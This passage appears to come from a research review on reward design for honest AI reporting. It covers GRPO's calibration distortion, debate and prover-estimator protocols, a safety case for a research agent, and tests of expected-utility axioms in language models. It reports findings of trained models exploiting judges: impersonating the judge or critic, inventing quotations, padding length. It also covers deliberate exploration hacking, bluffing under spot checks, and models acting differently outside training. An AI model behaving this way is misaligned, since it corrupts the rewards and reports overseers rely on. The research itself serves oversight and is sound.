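This formula uses only the average reward of each output, so the algorithm imposes risk neutrality and reduction whatever the model prefers. Suppose an honest report earns 3,000 points and a bluff earns 4,000 with probability 80%, or 3,200 on average. A model that submits each half the time averages 3,100, so training makes the bluff more likely because it is 100 points above that average, and the honest report less likely because it is 100 below. If the judge examines only a quarter of reports, these differences shrink to 25 points, but training still favours the bluff.

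A designer who trains this way therefore gains nothing from the binarized scoring rule, because replacing a score of 0.94 with a 94% chance of scoring 1 leaves the average update unchanged and makes each update noisier. Developers usually want less noise. For example, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask their judge for eight verdicts on each debate and reward each debater with the share of verdicts it wins.

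### Dividing by the spread of the scores

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular variant, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other. In the standard form, which *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) writes out, an output's reward is replaced by

(R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

with a tiny ε to avoid dividing by zero. Subtracting the mean is harmless. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that for forecasts it only shrinks the average update by a factor of 1 − 1/G, where G is the size of the group. Dividing by the standard deviation can do harm when a single chance event affects every score in the group.

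Forecasting is the clearest case, because all the forecasts in a group concern the same event. Let σ₁ be the spread of their scores if the event happens and σ₀ the spread if it does not, with μ₁ and μ₀ the corresponding means. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that if the event has probability p and the group is large, the average push on a report r is approximately

p[s(r, 1) − μ₁]/σ₁ + (1 − p)[s(r, 0) − μ₀]/σ₀.

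Without the two divisions, this would be the report's average score minus a constant, and a proper rule would make r = p the best report. The divisions change the weight on each outcome, so the best report becomes

p′ = (p/σ₁) / [p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀].

If the true probability is 0.7 and the scores are spread twice as widely when the event does not happen, p′ is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82. The scoring rule is still proper, but training rewards the report that would be honest if the probability were 0.82.

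This distortion is also self-reinforcing. Under a smooth proper rule, a forecaster whose belief is r can't gain on average by moving its report slightly away from r. A small change in the report must therefore move the score r/(1 − r) times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. If the model's reports cluster tightly around r, that is also the ratio of σ₀ to σ₁, and the odds of the target, the report that training rewards, are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current report. Reports near 0.67 give the example's ratio of two and a target of 0.82. Once reports cluster near 0.82, the target is 0.92, and from 0.92 it moves to 0.96. Whenever the true probability is above one half, the target stays higher than the current reports until they reach the highest value the model can give.

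The same division can damage peer prediction. If a group contains only two different reports from Alice, both scored against a single report from Bob, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the two scores and preserves only their order. Alice would then learn to hide flaws, as in training on pairs of answers, even though reporting them earns more on average.

When each output gets its own independent draw, as when separate judges decide separate debates, the spread in a large group hardly depends on any one draw. Dividing by the spread then changes the size of the update on each prompt, and so the trade-offs between prompts, but not which outputs the update favours. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the plain method maximises the average probability of a correct answer, while GRPO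 comes close to maximising the average of arcsin(√t), where t is the probability of a correct answer on each question.

On that scale, raising the success rate on one question from 90% to 99% adds 0.22, while raising it on another from 50% to 60% adds only 0.10, even though the second change adds more correct answers. Drawing a question and then an answer to it is a compound lottery, and an objective like this one does not value that lottery by its overall chance of success. This matters for guarantees such as the one for prover-estimator debate, whose soundness bound is an average over questions.

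### Overconfidence in trained forecasters

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect on forecasts with two experiments. In the first, they generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, drawing each category's true rate of "yes" uniformly between 0 and 1. A minimal model learned which of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, to report for each category. Its reward was the logarithmic score of the reported probability, given the actual answer. They compared GRPO with a version without the division and with two other policy-gradient methods.

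In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Each question asked whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in a cell's other genes, and the model answered with a probability. The researchers then tested the model on genes that had not been perturbed in the training data.

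| | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, synthetic questions | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy, synthetic questions | 75% | 75% |
| Calibration error, gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Accuracy, gene experiments | 67% | 68% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model reports and how often the events happen. With the division, the synthetic model reported 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The true rates above one half average about 0.75, so the gap should be about 0.24, which matches what Bereket and Leskovec found. The problem also appeared in the gene experiment, which used groups of only four reports, so it isn't confined to the large groups in the derivation.

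Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on whether the reported probability is above or below 50%. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem, which would matter most for small risks. A forecaster trained this way could report a 1% chance of serious failure for a system that fails 30% of the time.

The other two methods, which don't divide by the spread, were about as well calibrated as GRPO without the division. Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one batch of data can change the model, and found no systematic bias even when they set the limit very low. So departing from the exact gradient doesn't always distort the incentives, and each change to the algorithm has to be checked separately.

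Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. In large groups, the rewarded probability of each outcome is proportional to its true probability divided by the spread of scores when that outcome occurs. The rewarded probabilities can be too confident, too cautious or in the wrong order. If three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the spread of scores is twice as large when the first occurs, the rewarded report is 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes the second outcome the most likely.

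They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and forecast events at several points before the outcome was known. Without the division, training reduced its quadratic error on held-out events from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. With the division, its probabilities got steadily worse over training, whether the reward was the quadratic or the logarithmic score, while its accuracy stayed about the same. In these runs, the distortion made the model overconfident.

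Ye and colleagues also point out a smaller problem with the logarithmic score. A forecaster scores minus infinity if an outcome it called impossible happens, so programmers put a floor under the score, for instance by treating every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. The floored rule is no longer proper. It can reward a forecaster for calling a rare event impossible, which matters to a judge worried about rare disasters. For example, a forecaster that believes an event has a 0.2% chance loses 0.0144 on average by saying so and 0.0138 by reporting zero.

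### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training runs subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. The objective becomes the average reward minus β times the relative entropy between the new model's outputs and the old model's. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of an output and R(y) is its average reward, the policy that maximises this objective gives each output a probability proportional to

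π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β).

The objective is still risk-neutral about what happens after an output, because chance events at that stage affect it only through the output's average reward. But the optimal policy no longer puts all its probability on the output with the highest average reward. Every output the starting model could have produced keeps some probability, and small differences in reward may barely change that probability.

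In the earlier prover-estimator debate example, an honest answer earned 1/256 more than a lie. Suppose the starting model is honest half the time. The best policy under the penalty is then honest 98% of the time with β = 0.001, but only 60% of the time with β = 0.01. The second policy's average reward is about 0.0016 below the maximum, which is eight times the tolerance that the guarantee allowed when ε was 0.05, so training could converge perfectly and still produce a prover that the theorem does not cover.

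Such a policy also responds to changes that an expected-utility agent would ignore. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise honesty from 60% to 98%, although the unit of utility is supposed to be arbitrary. (GRPO cancels this change by dividing by the spread of the scores, so the reward for honesty matters only relative to that spread.) Random checks can weaken honesty too. If honesty earns 0.02 more reward than lying and β is 0.01, a model that started out honest 50% of the time becomes honest 88% of the time. If the judge checks only a quarter of the answers and gives the rest zero reward, the difference falls to 0.005 and honesty to 62%. The model then lies three times as often, even though the ranking of the two answers satisfies independence.

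Developers can leave the penalty out, as *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) did when training models for mathematics and code. This removes the formal obstacle to a best response, but a training run of limited length may still end well before the model reaches one.

### Training on prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou tested whether training produces the behaviour that the theory of prover-estimator debate predicts. Their main experiment used two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as the prover and one as the estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and took a majority vote on the final sub-claims.

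Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned in every round, by reducing the squared error between its probabilities and the judge models' labels. The prover learned only in every fifth round, following the advice to let the estimator adapt first. Its updates used GRPO with a penalty for drift.

Neither model clearly improved. The prover's divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The estimator's error still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. Guan and Hou relate these results to the theory's assumptions.

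| Assumption | What they measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator is calibrated | Squared error of its probabilities | High variance, no consistent improvement |
| Arguments break down stably | Whether sub-claims fit the claims above them | Sub-claims drifted away from the original claim |
| Players respond optimally | Prover's reward and divergence | Flat divergence, reward near zero or negative |
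| The judge is reliable | Agreement between repeated judgements | Noisy rewards, weakly related to correctness |

They conclude that the failure is structural and not a result of scale or their implementation of the protocol. A modest version of this claim is right, since a proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show that gradient training will find it. But the experiment can't support the stronger version. A prover that updates every fifth round gets only 20 updates in 100 rounds, and the behaviour of a prover that hardly changes is little evidence of where one that learns would end up. Better evidence of a structural failure would be debaters that clearly learned to raise their rewards and became dishonest in doing so.

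The limits that Guan and Hou list support the same conclusion. They include small models, limited computing power, shallow debates, and no direct training in how to break an argument down. Guan and Hou also had no measure of obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. They say that the results do not refute the protocol, and they suggest getting a reliable judge and a calibrated estimator before training the two players together.

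### Stronger results from simpler debates

Researchers have had more success with simpler forms of debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain.

The strongest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics. The model played two roles: Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, which was not trained, judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. It gave eight verdicts, and Alice's reward was the share in her favour, while Bob's was the remainder. In the comparison runs, the judge assessed Alice's solution without a critic. The researchers used the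 known correct answers only to measure the results, except in a reference run that rewarded correct answers directly.

Without a critic, Alice learned to exploit the judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, and Alice's accuracy held up after its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7% against 72.6%. The run that used correct answers peaked at 77.3%. The lasting accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

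Two further findings fit the selection reading well. Kenton and colleagues told some Alices to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and they ended up solving problems normally. They also told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, but by the end of training he rarely conceded and often picked at ambiguities in the wording. His reward was the share of verdicts against Alice, so admitting that she was right could only lower it. In both cases training reinforced the behaviour that earned more reward, which made Alice more truthful and Bob less so.

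The rules also had to limit the length of Bob's criticisms. In early runs without a word limit, his criticisms kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training by default teaches players to exploit the judge, unless the rules restrict them. They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms.

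A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the judge could not reason before its verdict, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reviews these experiments, still considers exploitation of the judge an open problem and tests panels of several judges as a possible remedy.

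These results show that large models can learn from debate rewards, which Guan and Hou's models could not. They don't test the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, because Bob gives no probabilities and the argument doesn't break down into sub-claims. Kenton and colleagues also found that Bob learned to judge solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Better incentives might not remove this limit.

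### Convergence and exploration in the safety case

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows what a developer would have to add to such experiments. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and it rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
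3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, and even for that claim the developer must show that human judgements are free of large systematic errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested part of this without training. A critic helped a weaker judge label answers correctly in three of five pairings of models. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Elasky and colleagues say they do not test the assumptions about convergence and exploration, which belong to the first claim.

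Buhl and colleagues divide that first claim into three parts. Two models with realistic computing power must be able to play the equilibrium, training must have converged, and the result must be close to the best that either player could do. Proofs can support the first part, and rewards that have stopped rising support the second. For the third, they offer only weak evidence, which is that an equilibrium is easy to compute in small Stackelberg games where every strategy can be listed in a table. The strategies in a debate between language models can't be listed this way, and they have no good evidence that training will avoid getting stuck in a poor local equilibrium.

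Kenton and colleagues' data provide some evidence on the second part. They matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training. Bob stopped improving against a fixed Alice after roughly a quarter of the run, and Alice stopped improving against a fixed Bob after about 40%, with no clear sign that the two were cycling through strategies. This is decent evidence that training had settled, but the data would not reveal a strategy that neither player ever tried.

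Such strategies can exist without any intent by the model. Policy-gradient training only uses outputs that the model samples. Suppose Bob would produce a winning counterargument once in a million debates. A run of 100,000 debates has about a 10% chance of including it at all, so its high reward will probably never affect his training. A more worrying version is exploration hacking, in which a model holds back such a strategy on purpose. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the recovery of withheld performance, and that gains on one topic may not carry over to another.

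Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't missing much reward by leaving strategies untried. They suggest training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If her reward barely falls, it probably didn't depend on Bob playing below his ability. They also suggest taking many samples from a trusted model and using the best score as a minimum for what the trained model should achieve. An exploration guarantee requires an estimate of the missing reward, but no definition of scheming. It helps only if the reward is accurate. Under Kenton and colleagues' early rules, more thorough exploration would have made Bob better at exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

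### Outside the training distribution

A guarantee about average reward covers only the questions that training draws from. Two policies can earn the same average reward on those questions and behave quite differently elsewhere, and the training algorithm does not select between them. For example, a model might answer honestly in every training debate but stop being honest when it recognises that it is no longer in training.

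Learning to persuade a judge may also transfer to new questions more easily than learning to be right. Kenton and colleagues compared rewards on training problems with rewards on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from an answer key, and cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap more for the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas each mathematical problem needs its own skills.

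The safety case relies on continued training during deployment to handle unfamiliar questions. Debates evaluate every action the agent takes, and the developers update the model at regular intervals. Suppose one decision can do at most ρ of damage and the developers update the model every k decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions grows roughly as ρk√T. An objective that leaves a share ε′ of decisions wrong adds a loss of about ρε′T. Over 10,000 decisions with an update after each one, the first loss is about 100ρ and an error rate of 5% adds about 500ρ. More frequent updates can't reduce this added loss.

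The argument then depends on how much harm a few errors can do. Buhl and colleagues assume conservatively that every error is as harmful as possible, and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 5% of them wrong, it takes 50 bad actions. The argument holds if sabotage requires 100 bad actions but fails if it requires 20. To keep errors from adding up, the developers would run the agent in a data centre with no outside connection and reset it after each task.

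Buhl and colleagues concede that the third and fourth claims both fail when a single action could be catastrophic, because training updates the agent only after the damage is done. They suggest applying the same training to actions the agent is considering, before it carries any out. That could keep the error rate down, but it wouldn't fully repair the fourth claim, since one bad action that the debate misses could still be catastrophic.

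## Tests of the axioms on trained language models

If a truthfulness guarantee is interpreted as a claim about incentives, the model has to rank uncertain rewards the way the proof assumes. Researchers test this by giving language models choices, often between lotteries, and checking whether the answers are consistent with each other.

### From a prompt to a verdict

An independence test can use the earlier example of the honest report and the bluff. One prompt offers a choice between 3,000 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Another offers a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. A model that satisfies independence prefers the 3,000-point option in both prompts or in neither.

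One answer to each prompt proves little, so the tester asks each question many times in separate conversations. Half the prompts list the options in reverse order, because many models favour the first option. The tester also varies the wording and the numbers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

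Suppose the model chooses the certain 3,000 points in 34 of 40 conversations, and the 25% chance of 3,000 in 24 of 40. The drop from 85% to 60% looks like a violation, but an expected-utility agent that makes random errors could produce it. Dividing both options' chances of winning by four also divides the difference between their expected utilities by four, and errors are more common when the options are closer. Under the standard logistic model of errors, the log odds of choosing the 3,000-point option also fall to a quarter, which turns 85% into 61%. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) warns that tests on people have the same bias against expected utility.

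The verdict changes if the model chooses the 25% chance of 3,000 in only 12 of the 40 conversations. Errors of this kind never make an agent more likely than not to choose the option it prefers less, and an agent that chose by coin toss would have less than a 1% probability of picking the 25% chance 12 times or fewer. If the reversal also appears in both orders and under every wording, the tester can call it a stable violation.

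When a model's internal scores can be read, one run per prompt is enough to find its odds of giving each answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses the scores a model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token. At the standard sampling setting, the difference between these scores is the log odds of answering A rather than B. Suppose A leads by 3 when it labels the safer of two portfolios, and by 1 when the labels are swapped. Half the difference between the two leads is 1, which reflects a preference for the safer portfolio. The remaining 2 of the original lead of 3 reflects a preference for the label A or its position.

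When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models favoured one label at least 95% of the time on average. Buchanan and Foster consider this label bias harmless, since the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. It could do more harm in a protocol where honesty is rewarded only slightly more than lying, as in prover-estimator debate, because the model may also choose by label when two options are nearly equal in value.

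### Transitivity and completeness

Most guarantees on the incentive reading need transitivity, which rules out preferences that run in a circle. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested it by having 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The largest models' choices among three events ran in a circle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models were also less often indifferent, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better.

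In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a harder test from the same material. They turned each of 100 events into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated events. For example, a model that prefers a modest recovery of an endangered species to some other event should also prefer a full recovery to that event. A model passes for a given ladder and unrelated event if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

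On average, only 59.5% of the comparisons between a ladder and an event passed, although the models ordered two versions of the same ladder correctly 97% of the time. Larger models were not reliably better. With reasoning, the pass rate was 58% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 74% for Mini and 59% for the full GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, the rates were 25%, 54% and 41%.

These results are closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues than they look. A ladder has six steps and fails if any one goes the wrong way. If the steps were independent, a 59.5% pass rate would mean that only about one step in twelve was reversed. The ladders also consist of close comparisons, while randomly chosen events are often far apart in value.

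The test can also overstate how well a model does, because a model that rejects every version of a ladder passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80%, but only 58% of its results showed a statistically significant trend along the ladder, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also lowered that share for all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may come from models responding less to the differences between versions.

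Other tests find few outright cycles. In Buchanan and Foster's test of portfolio choices, Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent in 86% of the chains they checked, and every other model was consistent in at least 95%. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found violations in some chat and instruction-following versions of Llama 2 and 3, but none in the base models.

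A model can avoid cycles and still have no single ranking. If its choices reflect one ranking plus random error, and it chooses X over Y 80% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, it should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b systematically broke this rule on moral dilemmas, even with the prompt and the order of options held fixed. Its title suggests the model does this because it switches between several rankings. If so, a protocol could make honest reporting the best choice under one ranking but not under another.

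Completeness is harder to test, because a model told to answer "A" or "B" will pick one whether or not it has a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an indifferent agent also satisfies the axiom. A better test would improve one option slightly and check whether the model becomes more likely to choose it.

### Independence, dominance and reduction

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four expected-utility axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. To test continuity, for example, they offered models a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points and checked that the model switched only once. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not, across model families and sizes.

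The independence part of the test may have been too easy. In the sample prompt, the model is told to maximise its money and chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, each with $10 otherwise. The first option stochastically dominates the second. The pessimist that bluffs under random checks would also pass, because it violates independence only when a higher prize comes with a lower chance of winning. A good score on such items supports the premise of a win-or-lose debate, that the agent prefers better chances, but is little evidence about how the agent behaves under random checks.

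Mazeika and colleagues offer broader evidence. They used a model's choices to estimate its utility for a lottery, then compared that with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The gap shrank as models grew, even for lotteries whose probabilities the model had to infer, such as the result of an election. This is encouraging because expected utility implies independence, but a small average gap can hide preference reversals between options of nearly equal value. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) proves that if choices nearly satisfy independence, some expected-utility function approximates them. This result is reassuring when honesty is better by a wide margin, but much less so when the margin is small.

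Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse third option often changed the relative odds of choosing the first two. This violates "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a condition on the menu of options that is different from the independence axiom. They also found that every model preferred portfolios with a higher average return and less risk, which they describe as respecting stochastic dominance. But a portfolio can have a higher average and less risk without stochastically dominating another. For example, a certain 6% return has both advantages over an even chance of 0% or 10%, but does not dominate it, because only the gamble can reach 10%.

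A search of the literature in December 2026 found no study designed to test first-order stochastic dominance in current models, and none on reduction. The lack of studies on reduction is more serious, because the binarized scoring rule and every multi-stage debate with random outcomes rely on it. A simple test would ask the model to choose between a single draw with a 58% chance of winning and two successive draws, both of which it must win, with a 75% chance on each. The two draws give a 56% chance overall. Models that reason can do this multiplication, but that doesn't establish that they satisfy reduction, since people who had a calculator to do it for them still misreported under the binarized rule.

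### Attitude to risk

Risk neutrality matters for scoring rules, markets, peer prediction and prover-estimator debate. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models choose a gamble over a sure amount.

| Model | Gamble has the higher average | Averages are equal | Gamble has the lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 28% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 26% | 6% |
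| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 38% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 38% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 57% | 54% |

Most of these models follow the average closely. When the averages are equal, they tend to choose the sure amount, which could be mild caution or a default way of breaking ties. GPT-5 Nano's rate in those cases was 14% in one version of the task and 44% in another, which suggests the default is at least part of the reason.

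Buchanan and Foster found more caution, in models that had to answer with a single token and no reasoning. They describe a portfolio's value to the model as

μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Offered a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, or a 10% return with a standard deviation of 25%, the first model prefers the riskier portfolio (7.8 against 5.6) and the second prefers the safer one (4.4 against 1.7).

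These values are large enough to matter for a forecaster. For small returns, β corresponds to exponential utility with θ between about 0.6 and 2.3 per 100 points. If a model were equally cautious about points under the quadratic scoring rule and believed a probability was 0.75, it would report 0.70 at the lower θ and 0.63 at the higher. Nobody has tested whether models show the same caution under the scoring rule.

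That is doubtful, because a model's attitude to risk varies with the task. GPT-4o mini is risk-averse in the portfolio choices, yet it took more than half of the gambles whose average payoff was below the sure amount. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that Claude and DeepSeek models were strongly risk-seeking in another betting task, and that every model distorted probabilities more than people did.

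The prompt also affects a model's attitude to risk. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, was close to risk-neutral by default but never gambled when the prompt told it to act afraid. A designer who corrects a scoring rule for a model's θ therefore needs to measure θ under the prompts the protocol will use.

Qwen3-4B also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. If it still preferred the known chance when betting against the same uncertain event, no single probability for that event could explain its choices. It would then lack the probabilistic sophistication that the binarized scoring rule requires, even though it is nearly risk-neutral when the odds are known.

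### Bets that guarantee a loss

Another way to measure incoherence is to calculate how much a trader could win from a model without risk. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per unit staked:

max over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of the minimum over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, Mᵢⱼ is 1 if outcome j includes event i and 0 if not, and a negative stake is a bet against the event. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. A trader who sells the model half a unit of each bet receives 0.55 and pays out 0.50 whatever happens, for a profit of 0.05.

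*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for such bets where a model gives different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, rates a narrow event as more likely than a broader one that includes it, or gives an event and its opposite probabilities that don't add up to one.

Forecasts can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance now, but the forecasts it would make after seeing the next piece of evidence average only 50%. A trader can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens for 60 cents, then buy it back later at the model's new price. A side bet on the evidence, at odds the model considers fair, removes the trader's risk from not knowing that price in advance. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) proves that such bets can take at most D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth, where D is the distance between the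 two forecasts. With D = 0.1, that is about 9%.

Like the earlier betting argument, these calculations assume that the model accepts every bet. The assumption holds by design in prover-estimator debate, because Bob can't decline Alice's bets against his probabilities. Incoherent answers therefore directly reduce his reward.

### Training for coherence

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalising axiom violations during training, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. One penalty is the guaranteed betting profit, and another applies to choices made within a budget. Suppose a model spends $100 on bundle X when bundle Y would have cost $95, and at other prices spends $100 on Y when X would have cost $90. These choices are contradictory because the model chose each bundle over the other when the other was cheaper. The contradiction disappears if a bundle counts as affordable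 only when it costs less than 95% of the budget, so the penalty is 0.05.

The third penalty tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain how a model divides money between possible states of the world. It is the most relevant penalty to scoring rules, because a report depends on both belief and utility. Andrews found no such test on language models and did not train a model on any of the penalties.

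The studies Andrews reviews suggest that some gains carry over to new problems. Training models on the predictions of a Bayesian model improved their reasoning about probabilities on new tasks. Rewarding forecasts for accuracy also reduced opportunities for arbitrage, although the training didn't target them.

Imposing coherence directly has had mixed effects on accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) adjusted a model's probabilities to make them coherent, without further training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on statements paired with paraphrases. Forcing two paraphrases to agree can pull the better estimate toward the worse one. Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage-free forecaster was no more accurate than before. So far, rewarding accuracy seems to improve coherence more reliably than rewarding coherence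 improves accuracy.

Developers can also train a model to have a particular attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward a β of 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, and separately toward 0.0045. On new portfolio choices, the two versions had β values of 0.00009 and 0.00456, and their label bias almost disappeared. A designer could use this method to fit the forecaster to the scoring rule instead of changing the scoring rule to suit the forecaster. But the new choices were of the same kind as those in training, so the result doesn't show that the model would be risk-neutral about points in a debate.

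### Do the answers reveal preferences?

Many economists treat preferences as shorthand for coherent choice, one of the readings that Bergemann and colleagues describe. On that view, a model that satisfies the axioms has preferences in the only sense a guarantee needs. Commercial pressure may also make models more coherent. Buchanan and Foster point out that a trading partner could repeatedly take money from a model with circular choices, so companies that use models as agents have a reason to demand more coherent ones.

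The essay *there are no coherence theorems* objects that the expected-utility theorem does not mention exploitation. Linking the axioms to exploitation requires separate arguments about trades, and an agent can avoid losing money without satisfying every axiom, for example by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. Commercial pressure also corrects only violations that cost someone money. The pessimist that is honest under full checking and bluffs under spot checks loses nothing that a customer would notice. Pressure to maximise average reward would make it consistent by making it bluff in both cases.

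Others doubt that a model's answers to hypothetical gambles are good evidence of how it behaves under a protocol's reward. In one transcript from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B chooses between $20 and $30. Its written reasoning is that it can't receive money and so should answer "Indifferent", but it then chooses the $30. Ku and colleagues caution that a model may fail a test because of how a question is phrased and not because it lacks ability. A pass can also mislead, if the model recognises a textbook problem and gives the textbook answer.

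Mazeika and colleagues offer the best reply to these doubts. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility, estimated from their earlier choices, more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance with many options, but the choice is hypothetical here too. Andrews also cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their decisions. This is a problem for any scoring rule, because the probability a model reports may not be the one it acts on.

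Testing a model inside a protocol would be more informative. A developer could estimate θ from a model's choices between lotteries, then have the model forecast events with known odds under the quadratic rule, with its scores counting toward its training reward. If the estimated θ is 1 and the known probability is 0.75, the predicted report is 0.68. If the model reports 0.75 instead, its lottery choices predict its behavior under the protocol poorly. None of the studies described here makes that comparison.
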